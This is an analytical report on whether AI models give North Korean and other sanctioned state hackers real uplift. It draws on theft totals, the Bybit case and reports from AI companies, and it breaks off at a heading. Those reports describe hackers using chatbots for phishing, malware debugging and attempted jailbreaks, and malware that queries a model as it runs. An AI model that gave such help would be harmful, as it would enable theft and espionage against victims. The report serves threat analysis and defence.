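# How much AI helps sanctioned state hackers: the evidence on North Korea and its limits

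## The operators, the sanctions and the meaning of uplift

North Korea has run state hacking units since at least 2009 and has used them to steal cryptocurrency since about 2017. Some of the world's strictest sanctions cut its hackers off from banks, legal work abroad and most of what foreign companies sell. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at any given time, could make up for some of those shortages. They write fluent English and code, and they increasingly work as agents, using tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Researchers disagree about whether this has made the hackers of North Korea and other sanctioned governments materially more capable. The public evidence runs from February 2024, when AI companies first reported state hackers among their users, to October 2026, when thieves whom the FBI identifies as North Korean robbed the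 cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

### The operators

Most North Korean (DPRK) hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence agency. The fullest public account of its structure is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's eleven member governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, track sanctions violations now that the UN panel of experts that did this has disbanded. The report lists at least seven hacking groups in the RGB's 3rd Bureau alone.

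Three offices there matter most. The 110 Research Institute runs groups that specialize in stealing money, including TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. The 63 Research Center runs Kimsuky, which spies on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, mostly in South Korea and the United States. Office 970 runs Andariel, also called APT45, which steals military and nuclear technology. Andariel also extorts ransoms and spends the money on running costs such as rented servers.

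Famous Chollima, a name coined by the security company CrowdStrike, is harder to tie to one part of the government. The name covers people who pose as recruiters to rob software developers, as well as the remote-worker scheme, in which North Korea places its people in foreign remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. The remote workers belong to several parts of the government, including the defense ministry, the munitions department and the ministry that manages the nuclear program.

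| Group | Other names in use | Where it sits | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | Jade Sleet, UNC4899; part of what researchers used to call APT38 or Bluenoroff | RGB, 110 Research Institute | Large cryptocurrency thefts |
| Famous Chollima | Void Dokkaebi; Contagious Interview (the false recruiters); Wagemole, Nickel Tapestry, UNC5267 (the remote workers) | Unconfirmed for the false recruiters; several ministries for the remote workers | Thefts through fake job offers; wages from fraudulent jobs |
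| Kimsuky | APT43, Emerald Sleet, Velvet Chollima, Thallium, Earth Kumiho | RGB, 63 Research Center | Espionage on foreign policy |
| Andariel | APT45, Onyx Sleet, Silent Chollima | RGB, Office 970 | Theft of military technology; ransoms |
| Lazarus Group | Hidden Cobra, Diamond Sleet, Labyrinth Chollima, Zinc | Umbrella term; in strict use, the groups of the 110 Research Institute | Varies with the speaker |

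North Korean hacking groups have many names because each security company labels what it sees in its own customers' networks. Each company tracks clusters, which are sets of intrusions that share enough tools, servers or targets to look like the work of one team. Microsoft gives its North Korean clusters names ending in "Sleet", CrowdStrike uses "Chollima", and Google's Mandiant uses numbers. OFAC (2024), the US Treasury's sanctions office, listed Kimsuky with seven aliases.

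Companies use different names for the groups and also draw the boundaries between them differently. Lazarus is the worst case. The US sanctions of 2019 treated Andariel and Bluenoroff as subgroups of it, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *OFAC targets North Korean state-sponsored cyber attackers* (2019). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team now puts Andariel in a separate office, splits Bluenoroff into TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, and warns that people often use "Lazarus" imprecisely. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord, 2026), from the security company Trend Micro, describes the company's equivalent of Famous Chollima as either a faction of Lazarus or a closely related group.

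North Korean operations are hard to attribute to a single unit with confidence, partly because of how the units are organized. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, last revised in July 2026, reports that North Korea forms and reshuffles units as its priorities change, and that the units share staff, servers and malicious code. Mandiant interprets these overlaps as a sign of pooled resources, and Google Cloud researchers date a marked shift to the 2020 pandemic. Andariel has also drawn remote workers into its hacking operations, The Hacker News (2025) reported, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. Even the RGB's name may be out of date, since Daily NK and Grey Dynamics' *North Korean Intel Reorg* both report that it has become the Reconnaissance Information General Bureau.

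All this weakens attribution, which is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about which group or state was behind an operation. Investigators can often be fairly sure of the country but not the unit. Suppose an AI company reports that Famous Chollima used its model in March, and investigators blame TraderTraitor for a theft in April. The only link between the model and the theft is then the country. The two units may well have shared tools, but that would need evidence. AI may also make attribution harder. Investigators used to treat technical skill as a clue to who was behind an attack, but *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that they no longer can.

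### What the sanctions deny

The UN listed the RGB in March 2016, which obliges every member state to freeze its assets and expel anyone working for it. In 2017, Resolution 2375 barred member states from giving North Koreans work permits, and Resolution 2397 gave governments until December 2019 to send home those already earning an income on their territory. A North Korean programmer therefore has almost no lawful way to get a foreign job, which is why the remote workers apply under other people's names.

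The American sanctions affect everyday business more. The United States sanctioned the RGB in January 2015. In September 2019 it added Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group*). In May 2023 it sanctioned the 110 Research Institute and the Pyongyang University of Automation, which trains hackers for the RGB (Willkie, *OFAC takes aim at DPRK cyber actors*, 2023). It added Kimsuky on November 30, 2023.

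A listing freezes the group's assets that are in the United States or held by Americans, and bars Americans from dealing with the group. The ban covers both providing funds, goods or services to the group and receiving them from it, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed group. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for a listed person risks losing its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it deals in dollars.

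Because of the sanctions, the groups cannot openly hold a bank account, and they have to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash through traders and middlemen. An American company that rents Kimsuky a server or sells it an AI subscription breaks the law. Hardware is also hard to get, because UN resolutions broadly prohibit North Korean access to dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses). Lee and colleagues therefore expect North Korean groups to depend on other people's AI platforms, since the country cannot match foreign investment in the technology. However, they also think that a defense pact with Russia has opened a way to powerful computers. The sanctions also do little to block open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and run them on their own machines, without buying anything and out of the developer's sight.

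The sanctions have many other gaps. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found North Korean computer workers in at least eight countries and traced laundered money to at least fifteen Chinese banks. Ukrainian brokers sold bundles of verified accounts on job, payment and networking sites for $120 to $160. According to the U.S. Treasury, the remote workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. Arms sales to Russia and the thefts together made up most of North Korea's foreign currency earnings that year, and the monitoring team thinks the total was probably higher than before the UN tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

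North Korea is "resource-constrained" less in money than in lawful access and people who can pass as foreigners. A state with that income can pay for a few hundred AI subscriptions if it finds a seller, and fluent AI models plausibly help with the shortage of people who can pass as foreigners. Skill is a weaker constraint than outsiders tend to assume. The monitoring team puts the sophistication of North Korea's hacking program close to that of China's and Russia's, so AI has less room to improve it than it would with beginners.

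Iran's state groups also work under heavy sanctions, but they mostly spy, disrupt rival countries' infrastructure and run influence campaigns, with extortion as a sideline. The value of an extra stolen document or a day's disruption is hard to measure. North Korea's thefts are easier to measure because each has a date, a victim and a dollar value, and investigators can trace the stolen coins on public ledgers. Most of the evidence on AI and sanctioned hackers concerns North Korea for this reason, and because the monitoring team says it steals "at a scale unmatched by any other government".

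### How a theft runs

A typical cryptocurrency theft begins with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, for example through a fake recruiter or job interview. Phishing is social engineering by message, in which the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts in order to obtain a password or get a file opened. The file usually carries malware, software written to spy on, damage or take control of a computer. The thieves then look for a way from that computer to the money. A hot wallet, a store of cryptocurrency that stays connected to the internet, is easier to empty than a cold wallet, which goes online only when its owner moves funds. Some attackers skip the deception and use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when attackers find or use it.

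AI could plausibly help at each of these steps, but it provides uplift only if that help changes the outcome.

### What counts as uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". A slightly stricter version keeps the group's resources fixed:

**Uplift = what a group achieves with AI − what the same people, with the same money and time, would have achieved without it**

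The second term is the counterfactual baseline, or what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it because the group did use AI, so every claim about uplift depends on an estimate of it.

AI use is much easier to document than uplift, but it is weak evidence of uplift. A hacker who asks a chatbot to translate an email gets almost no uplift, because a free translation website would have done nearly as well. Even heavy use proves little more, because hackers, like other people, adopt tools for convenience.

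Comparing a group's takings before and after it adopts AI is also unreliable, because other things change at the same time. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea stole about 50 percent more cryptocurrency in 2024 than in 2023, but it also believes that North Korea now has more people working on hacking than ever before. Extra staff or higher coin prices would have raised the total without any AI.

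Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast an operation moves, how many victims it reaches, and how far it gets into each victim's systems. These are sensible measures, and an AI company can often observe them directly. But they describe the attacker's work, while the definition of uplift is about harm, and a gain on these measures doesn't always mean more harm. An intrusion that takes a day instead of a week does extra damage only if the attackers use the saved days for something else or the defenders would have caught the slower version.

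It also matters whether AI gives a group a new capability or lets it do more of the same work with the same staff. A team that could never find zero-days and now finds them has gained a new capability. If it used to write fifty false job offers a week and now writes five hundred, it has only increased its output. One rough test is whether more staff would have produced the same result. Both kinds count as uplift under the definition above, because that definition holds staff constant. For North Korea, though, increased output may matter less than it appears to, since the state trains its own hackers and could have assigned more of them to the job. A new capability is harder to get by adding people, so evidence of one should weigh more.

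### A worked example

A simple formula shows where AI could matter:

**Expected takings = targets approached × share compromised × average loss**

Take a group that, without AI, approaches 1,000 people in a year, compromises 1 percent of them and steals $100,000 from each victim on average. It has ten victims and takes $1 million. (These figures, and those that follow, are invented.)

AI could raise each factor. If a model drafts the messages, the same staff can approach more people. Better English and a better-prepared false identity might raise the share who fall for it. Help with reading a company's unfamiliar code might let the thieves get from one employee's laptop to the wallet that holds most of the money, and so raise the average loss. Because the factors multiply, doubling all three would bring in eight times as much.

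Raising only the number of approaches brings in far less money. The group presumably chose its first 1,000 targets because they looked promising. If AI lets it approach 9,000 more, those people will tend to hold less cryptocurrency or be harder to fool. If 0.2 percent of them are fooled and lose $40,000 each, the group gains 18 more victims and another $720,000.

| Case | Targets approached | Share compromised | Average loss | Expected takings |
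|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| All three factors doubled | 2,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Ten times the approaches, weaker added targets | 10,000 | 0.28% | about $61,400 | $1.72 million |

Approaching ten times as many people brings in 1.72 times as much money, and even that may be an overestimate, because everyone who replies takes up an operator's time unless an AI agent also handles the conversation. A false job offer sent to ten times as many people will also reach a security researcher sooner, and then it will work less well on everyone, including the original thousand.

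Real thefts are more lopsided than the example. The Bybit theft alone made up almost nine-tenths of what North Korea stole between January and September 2025, by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's count. Extra approaches to ordinary targets therefore add little to the total. To raise it much, AI would have to help the thieves reach the main wallets of a big exchange.

The example also shows how an outsider can get the baseline wrong. Someone who sees takings rise from $1 million one year to $1.72 million the next might put the uplift at $720,000. If rising coin prices would have raised the old operation's takings to $1.5 million anyway, the uplift is $220,000.

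### Who sees what

Evidence about real operations comes from investigators who each see part of this formula. Provider-side evidence consists of the accounts, requests and answers an AI company sees when a group uses its models. It is good evidence of what the hackers were trying to do, and sometimes of how much labor they saved. It is usually much weaker evidence of whether anyone lost money, and it leaves out whatever the group did with a rival's model or an open-weight one. The company also chooses what to publish. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample.

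Victim-side evidence comes from victims' systems, the attackers' servers and the movement of stolen money. The monitoring team's totals for stolen cryptocurrency are one example. They combine government information with the work of Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, and Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and they include only thefts that the team could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. Such evidence covers the compromises and losses fairly well, at least for large thefts. It is poor at showing whether AI was involved, because investigators can seldom tell from finished malware how long it took to write or whether a person wrote it. To estimate the uplift in a real theft, an investigator would need both kinds of evidence about the same operation and would still have to guess at the baseline.

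## What North Korean hackers stole without known AI help, 2016 to early 2025

The best guide to what North Korean hackers could steal without AI is what they stole before they had capable AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the thefts up to then show what they could do with ordinary tools. The thefts of 2023 and 2024, and the Bybit theft of February 2025, are weaker evidence, because the hackers could have used a chatbot without investigators noticing. AI companies first reported state hackers among their users in February 2024.

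### From bank transfers to crypto bridges

North Korea's hackers first became famous for a revenge attack in 2014, when they broke into Sony Pictures, which was producing a comedy about the killing of Kim Jong Un. According to the security researcher samczsun in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the security company Novetta identified the Lazarus Group while analyzing that attack.

The hackers then turned to stealing money, and in February 2016 they tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million, as Sabin (2026) recounts in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*. According to American prosecutors, the hackers got in by emailing bank staff as an invented job applicant about a year before the theft. They then had to learn how the bank used SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, well enough to order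 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out Bangladesh's money. They also needed people in the Philippines to receive it.

The New York Fed held back most of the orders. One $20 million payment went out, but it was returned after another bank queried a misspelling of "foundation" in the recipient's name. A chatbot would have caught that mistake, which might have increased the amount stolen by $20 million, or about a quarter. The thieves still would not have received the far larger sum that the Fed held back.

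WannaCry was ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it hit hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, Sabin writes. It spread with a Windows attack tool that unknown people had taken from the US National Security Agency and published a month earlier, so the hackers did not need to find a way into all those machines themselves. Hardly any victims paid, and the ransoms came to only about $140,000. In February 2021 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three RGB programmers that covered Sony, the bank thefts and WannaCry.

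By then the hackers had turned to cryptocurrency. In March 2022 they robbed the Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity. A bridge moves cryptocurrency between blockchains (the public ledgers that record who owns which coins) and holds a large pool of coins to do so. The thieves took $625 million using stolen private keys, the secret codes that authorize payments, according to TRM Labs' *Inside North Korea's Crypto Heists* (2023), which cites the FBI. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, argues in *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* that the hackers bypassed the bridge's code and targeted the few parties who held the keys. The Ronin theft is the best benchmark for human skill because it happened eight months before ChatGPT's release.

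In 2023 the hackers moved to companies that hold or manage coins for customers, and then to big exchanges. They took about $100 million from users of Atomic Wallet that June. In May 2024 they took bitcoin worth $305 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which decided that December to close. TRM found that the hackers got into DMM and Bybit in similar ways. Someone posing as a recruiter or an investor persuaded an employee to open a file containing malware. The malware gave the thieves access to a developer's computer, and from there they worked towards the systems that approve withdrawals.

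### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, a Dubai exchange, kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet. Several people had to approve any transfer out of it through a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and the thieves attacked that supplier. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped with the investigation, explained the theft in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM.

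The attackers first compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer. They used social engineering, according to a report by the company Dfns that the same article cites. They then used the developer's access to change the code behind the approval page, and wrote the change to take effect when Bybit connected to its wallet.

On February 21, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a hot wallet. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected, but it sent a different transaction to the hardware devices that held their signing keys. That transaction altered the contract that controlled the wallet. The signers approved it without fully checking the details on the devices, and the thieves then moved $1.46 billion to their own addresses. Bybit's employees noticed something was wrong only after the money was gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

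Exchanges require several signatures so that one dishonest or careless person can't empty a wallet. At Bybit all the signers looked at the same page, so one false page could deceive them all. To exploit this, the thieves had to work out which supplier Bybit relied on, fool one of the supplier's developers, and understand both the supplier's code and Bybit's routine well enough that no one noticed the change. These skills are rare, but a well-trained team with time to prepare can have them without AI.

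The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) names TraderTraitor and lists some fifty addresses it tied to the group, so that exchanges could block the money. The FBI did not publish how it identified the thieves, and the public evidence comes mostly from tracing the money. Fierman said that the thieves moved the coins as North Korean hackers had after earlier thefts, first through intermediary addresses and then into bitcoin and other currencies through services that don't check customers' identities. Another gang could copy this pattern, so by itself it is only suggestive. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which counts only thefts it can attribute with high certainty, also includes Bybit in North Korea's total.

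None of these investigators reported that the thieves used AI. The Communications of the ACM article describes AI use only by defenders. Tracing companies used machine learning to follow the stolen coins, and Bybit's "AI Risk Engine" looked for suspicious withdrawals but did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point explained that such systems look for odd patterns in transactions, and that a transfer approved by the right people can look normal.

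The FBI and Chainalysis did not mention AI in their accounts of the Bybit theft, but that does not prove the hackers used none. The FBI wanted exchanges to freeze the coins, and Chainalysis was tracing the stolen funds. Neither task would reveal whether a hacker had asked a chatbot to polish a message or explain some code. Even in spring 2026, TRM's analysts had only "begun to speculate" that North Korean operators were using AI for reconnaissance and social engineering, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), and they were referring to newer thefts. Bybit is still a fair baseline case, though nobody has ruled out minor help from AI.

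### The yearly totals

Chainalysis and TRM both publish estimates of what North Korea steals each year. The table gives their latest figures, with the first published figure in brackets where it was very different.

| Year | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $500 million | (see 2017–2021) |
| 2019 | $200–300 million | (see 2017–2021) |
| 2020 | $200–300 million | (see 2017–2021) |
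| 2021 | almost $400 million | (see 2017–2021) |
| 2017–2021 together | no figure | about $1.4 billion |
| 2022 | $1.1 billion (first $1.7 billion) | $850 million |
| 2023 | $660.5 million (first $1.0 billion) | about $700 million |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | nearly $800 million |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | over $1.5 billion |
| Total to the end of 2025 | $6.75 billion | about $5.4 billion |

SecurityWeek reported Chainalysis' figures for 2018 to 2021. The $1.4 billion in TRM's column is the "nearly USD 3 billion" stolen since 2017, as given in TRM Labs' *TRM on the North Korea Threat* (2024), minus TRM's figures for 2022 and 2023. TRM's total to the end of 2025 is the $12.8 billion in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) minus the $7.4 billion that the report attributes to 2026, the year of the Binance theft.

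The trackers disagree mainly about which thefts North Korea committed. Both found that hackers of all kinds stole $2.2 billion in 2024, but Chainalysis attributed 61 percent of it to North Korea, while TRM attributed about 35 percent. TRM counted only attacks that it attributed to North Korea with moderate or higher confidence (TRM Labs, *Category deep-dive*, 2025). A stricter rule gives a smaller total and will miss some real North Korean thefts.

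Chainalysis has also cut its 2023 estimate by about a third because it decided that several large thefts were probably not North Korea's, according to its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). It replaced them with smaller thefts, so the number of incidents stayed at 20. Its estimate for 2022 fell too, from the $1.7 billion in OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* to the $1.1 billion in ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024* (2024). These revisions suggest that TRM was right, at least for those years, when it warned in August 2023 that the higher totals then in circulation probably included large thefts by other people.

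The UN panel of experts gave an even lower estimate for the early period. IFLScience (2022) reported that the panel counted $316.4 million stolen from 2019 to November 2020, while Chainalysis' figures imply $400 million to $600 million for 2019 and 2020.

These disagreements matter when looking for AI's effect in the totals. The hackers first had wide access to chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Between those years their takings rose 103 percent by Chainalysis' count, about 50 percent by the sanctions monitoring team's estimate, and roughly 14 percent by TRM's figures.

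Single thefts change the totals even more. Bybit made up 72 percent of Chainalysis' figure for 2025. Without it, the total would have been about $560 million, the lowest since 2021. Ronin made up more than half of Chainalysis' revised figure for 2022 and nearly three-quarters of TRM's. Chainalysis also found, in an analysis that Asia Times republished, that the hackers made 74 percent fewer known attacks in the record year of 2025 than in 2024.

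Without the Bybit theft, the hackers would probably have attempted more thefts that year, so the remaining money isn't what they would have made. Chainalysis thinks they slow down after a huge theft to concentrate on laundering the proceeds. Outside events could also affect how much they steal. In 2024, the daily value of North Korean thefts fell by about 54 percent after July 1, soon after Kim Jong Un signed a defense pact with Vladimir Putin. Chainalysis suggests that the two might be connected but doesn't claim that they are.

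### What held the groups back

North Korean hackers mostly get in by deceiving people, so they need foreign languages and believable identities. Chainalysis describes operators who pose as recruiters for well-known crypto and AI companies and run entire fake hiring processes. Others pose as investors and use pitch meetings to ask executives about their companies' systems. These roles require keeping up a conversation, often in English, with someone who knows the industry well, which few people who grew up in North Korea can do easily.

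Before AI, the groups paid outsiders to make up for some of this. The remote workers relied on hiring intermediaries, and American prosecutors indicted fourteen North Koreans over a scheme that made more than $88 million. Intermediaries take a cut and can be arrested, so a model that writes good English and helps maintain a false persona would save money and reduce risk, even if it didn't make the operation more successful.

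Skilled staff are harder to assess. Two defectors said in 2011 that hackers began training at schools inside and outside the country, and that some worked from China or Russia, according to Fortune (2023). The state has good reason to keep training them, since stolen cryptocurrency paid for about half of its ballistic missile program, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in the same article.

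The number of thefts gives some idea of how many operations the staff could run. Chainalysis counted four in 2020, seven in 2021, 20 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Its methods may have changed, but the rise was well under way before chatbots could have contributed much. Many of the extra thefts in 2024 were small, around $10,000 each, and Chainalysis linked some to remote workers.

The big thefts seem to depend more on time than on the number of hackers. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) describes the hackers as state employees who are willing to spend months on a single operation. A government can pay people for that long without income, but a criminal gang would find it hard. The long operations also mean that a few experienced teams probably do most of the valuable work, and North Korea can't quickly train more of them.

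Laundering may have limited the largest thefts more than anything else did, because the thieves have to move coins that investigators are watching. TRM reports that North Korea now subcontracts the whole process to Chinese brokers, who buy the coins at a discount and pay in yuan, in goods or by sending money to North Korean front companies. The United States indicted one Chinese broker, Wu Huihui, in 2023 on charges of laundering money stolen by Lazarus.

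Chainalysis found that this laundering took about 45 days after major thefts between 2022 and 2025. It interprets the consistent timing as a sign that the hackers are constrained by their limited access to ordinary finance and their dependence on particular middlemen. TRM thinks a backlog of coins from Ronin and another bridge theft, along with low coin prices, probably slowed the hackers in the first half of 2023.

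However, stolen coins don't always sit idle because of a laundering bottleneck. The Record (2022) reported that Chainalysis found more than $170 million from 49 thefts between 2017 and 2021 still unlaundered, and took it as evidence of "a careful plan, not a desperate and hasty one". North Korean hackers face little risk of arrest at home, so they can wait.

Parts of the laundering were already fast and automated before AI agents became useful. The thieves who robbed Atomic Wallet in 2023 used software to spread the coins through layers of addresses. After the Bybit theft, the launderers converted most of the stolen ether to bitcoin between February 24 and March 2. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence that AI took part in a theft. A model might manage the transfers better, but it can't provide the few hundred million dollars' worth of yuan that a broker needs.

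### Where AI had room to help

North Korea's hackers stole $625 million in one theft before ChatGPT existed and $1.46 billion in another with no reported help from AI, so they did not need AI to carry out a very large theft. The size of a single theft also depends on how much the victim keeps in its wallets, which AI doesn't change. Both facts left less room for AI to make the largest thefts larger.

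This argument applies to the size of a theft, but not to how often thefts happen. Ronin and Bybit came almost three years apart. If AI let the same teams prepare a theft that large every year, the uplift would be very large, even if none of the thefts looked more skillful than Bybit. Laundering would then be the obvious limit, unless the brokers could expand their capacity to match.

AI could have helped more where the groups lacked language skills and labor, as in finding targets, creating fake recruiters and writing to hundreds of people. But this work brings in a smaller part of the money, so the effect would be hard to find in the totals. If AI had raised all of North Korea's takings outside the Bybit hack by half in a year like 2025, it would have added about $280 million, or 14 percent of the year's total. The two trackers' estimates for 2024 differ by nearly twice that amount. An increase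 of that size would be visible, if at all, only in the records of individual operations.

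## The first misuse reports and the case for negligible uplift, February 2024 to November 2025

The first public evidence that North Korean hackers used AI came from the companies that supply it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google published five sets of findings between February 2024 and November 2025. For most of that time, they agreed that state hackers were using AI to do familiar work faster. The argument that the uplift is negligible rests mainly on these findings.

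### Five groups on OpenAI's services, February 2024

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked groups using OpenAI's services and closed the groups' accounts. Two were Chinese, one was Russian, one was Iranian, and the fifth was North Korea's Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet.

Kimsuky posed as universities and charities in 2023 to get foreign policy views from experts on North Korea, according to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). For the same campaign, the hackers used AI models to identify think tanks and experts and to draft text probably meant for phishing emails. They also asked the models about publicly known software flaws and for help with simple scripts and technical faults.

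Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group that Microsoft believes has ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, made similar requests. Its drafts included an email that pretended to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The group also asked for help writing software and avoiding detection on computers it had already broken into.

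Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and said that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen a particularly novel technique or a significant attack that used the models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Outside security experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI had also found that it added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that don't use AI.

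These judgements were about the models of 2023 and hackers who were still trying them out. Microsoft said it was publishing to expose early, incremental moves, and neither company predicted that AI would stay marginal.

### Google's wider sample, January 2025

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers many more groups. Google's threat intelligence staff reviewed the requests that known state hackers had typed into the Gemini web application and found groups from more than 20 countries, including more than ten Iranian groups and nine North Korean ones.

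Iranian hackers used Gemini more than any other country's hackers did. One group, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of that use. It researched defense experts, wrote and translated phishing material and looked up known software flaws. Other Iranian groups asked about drones, satellite jamming and Israel's missile defenses, which looks more like ordinary intelligence research than hacking.

The North Koreans asked about companies in 11 industries and 13 countries, the American and South Korean militaries, South Korean nuclear plants, and cryptocurrency. Some of them also wrote cover letters, probably for the remote-worker scheme. Google noticed that one group had already tried to hack organizations it asked about. This ties AI use to real operations, which few of the early findings do, but it doesn't show that the answers helped.

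North Korean hackers asked for help with malware and with troubleshooting scripts. One group asked for code to record from a webcam and repeatedly requested new versions, which Google thought might be a sign of frustration with the results.

Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Hackers were becoming more productive without gaining new capabilities. Gemini helped with common tasks and refused the more elaborate or openly malicious ones. A handful of users tried to bypass its safeguards with text copied from the internet, and all failed. One state group gave up after a refusal.

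### OpenAI's North Korean cases, 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts possibly linked to two North Korean groups. Some accounts behaved like Kimsuky, and others had potential links to APT38, an older label that covers some of the teams behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts. A company that OpenAI trusted had tipped it off about the accounts, according to OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025).

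The users wanted help with debugging, public tools for controlling other people's computers, and phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors and traders. OpenAI said the models had either refused or given answers that added no novel capability.

One user may have ended up worse off for asking for help with code, because in doing so they revealed the web addresses where the hackers were storing malware that security companies apparently did not know about. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and several companies' products now detect the files.

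OpenAI's next case, in October 2025, involved a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean. They worked on malware, ways to steal passwords stored in browsers, and phishing emails in Korean that imitated government offices and financial companies. Each account kept to one kind of task, an approach CyberScoop described as modular and factory-like. This pattern suggests that a team had divided up the work, and perhaps that its members used AI routinely.

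The accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had linked to North Korea, in which hackers sent phishing emails to South Korean diplomatic missions. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that the language, subjects and working hours fitted North Korean hackers, but that it could not make the attribution independently. It found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware.

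By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), which announced the October findings, gave the negligible-uplift view its best-known wording: attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

### Google changes its tone, November 2025

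A month later Google reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, and that some had begun to use malware that calls an AI model while it runs. The model writes some of the instructions that ordinary malware would already contain.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers four such programs. Google had seen two in real operations and classified the other two as experimental. It tied only one to a government group, Russia's APT28, which used it against Ukraine. It attributed none to North Korea or Iran.

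Google's North Korean and Iranian cases looked more like the earlier ones. A North Korean group called UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to research where wallet software stores its data, to draft messages for deceiving targets, and to try to write code for stealing coins. Some of the messages were in Spanish, including work-related excuses and requests to move a meeting. The group also used AI-generated images and video to impersonate people in the cryptocurrency industry, although Google did not say which company's tools had made them.

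UNC4899, Google's name for TraderTraitor, used Gemini to write code, research software flaws and improve its tools. Google thought the group was probably developing ways to attack web browsers and the devices that connect company networks to the internet.

The Iranian group APT42 continued with phishing and translation. It also tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions from databases of personal information, such as who owns a phone number or where someone has traveled. MuddyWater, another Iranian group, had mostly relied on public hacking tools but used Gemini for research while it developed its own malware. Google called this an evolution in the group's capability. MuddyWater also pasted a script containing a server address and an encryption key into Gemini, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

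Google described the UNC1069 and APT42 cases as similar to those of January, when hackers were seeking productivity, not new capabilities. It did not say this about the UNC4899 or MuddyWater cases, which are the best evidence from this period that AI might have been extending what a sanctioned group could do. But in both cases Google reported research and development, and no theft or break-in that depended on the result.

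### Why the uplift might be negligible

These findings make a serious case that AI helped the hackers very little. Most of the requests were for translation, research and debugging, which the hackers could already get from search engines, translation websites, public code and colleagues. When North Koreans asked Gemini about South Korea's nuclear plants, it gave them facts they could easily have found online. In October 2025, OpenAI said its models had given a Russian-speaking malware developer nothing he could not have obtained from several public sources.

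The models were also most likely to refuse the requests that would have helped attackers most. OpenAI said its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and Google said in January 2025 that Gemini had blocked content that would have improved attackers' capabilities.

Hackers who could already prepare a theft like Bybit had little to learn from a chatbot that could write short pieces of code. Using an American company's model also exposed them to people who wanted to stop them, as the leaked malware addresses and MuddyWater's encryption key showed. For some groups, that exposure might even have outweighed the help.

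Finally, AI companies read the requests, so they were better placed than anyone to notice if Kimsuky had learned a new method of attack from a model. Three companies looked for misuse over 21 months, and none reported that a North Korean or Iranian group had carried out an attack it could not have managed without their models.

This is good evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 did not give North Korean hackers new technical skills, but much weaker evidence that the uplift was negligible.

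### Speed and scale

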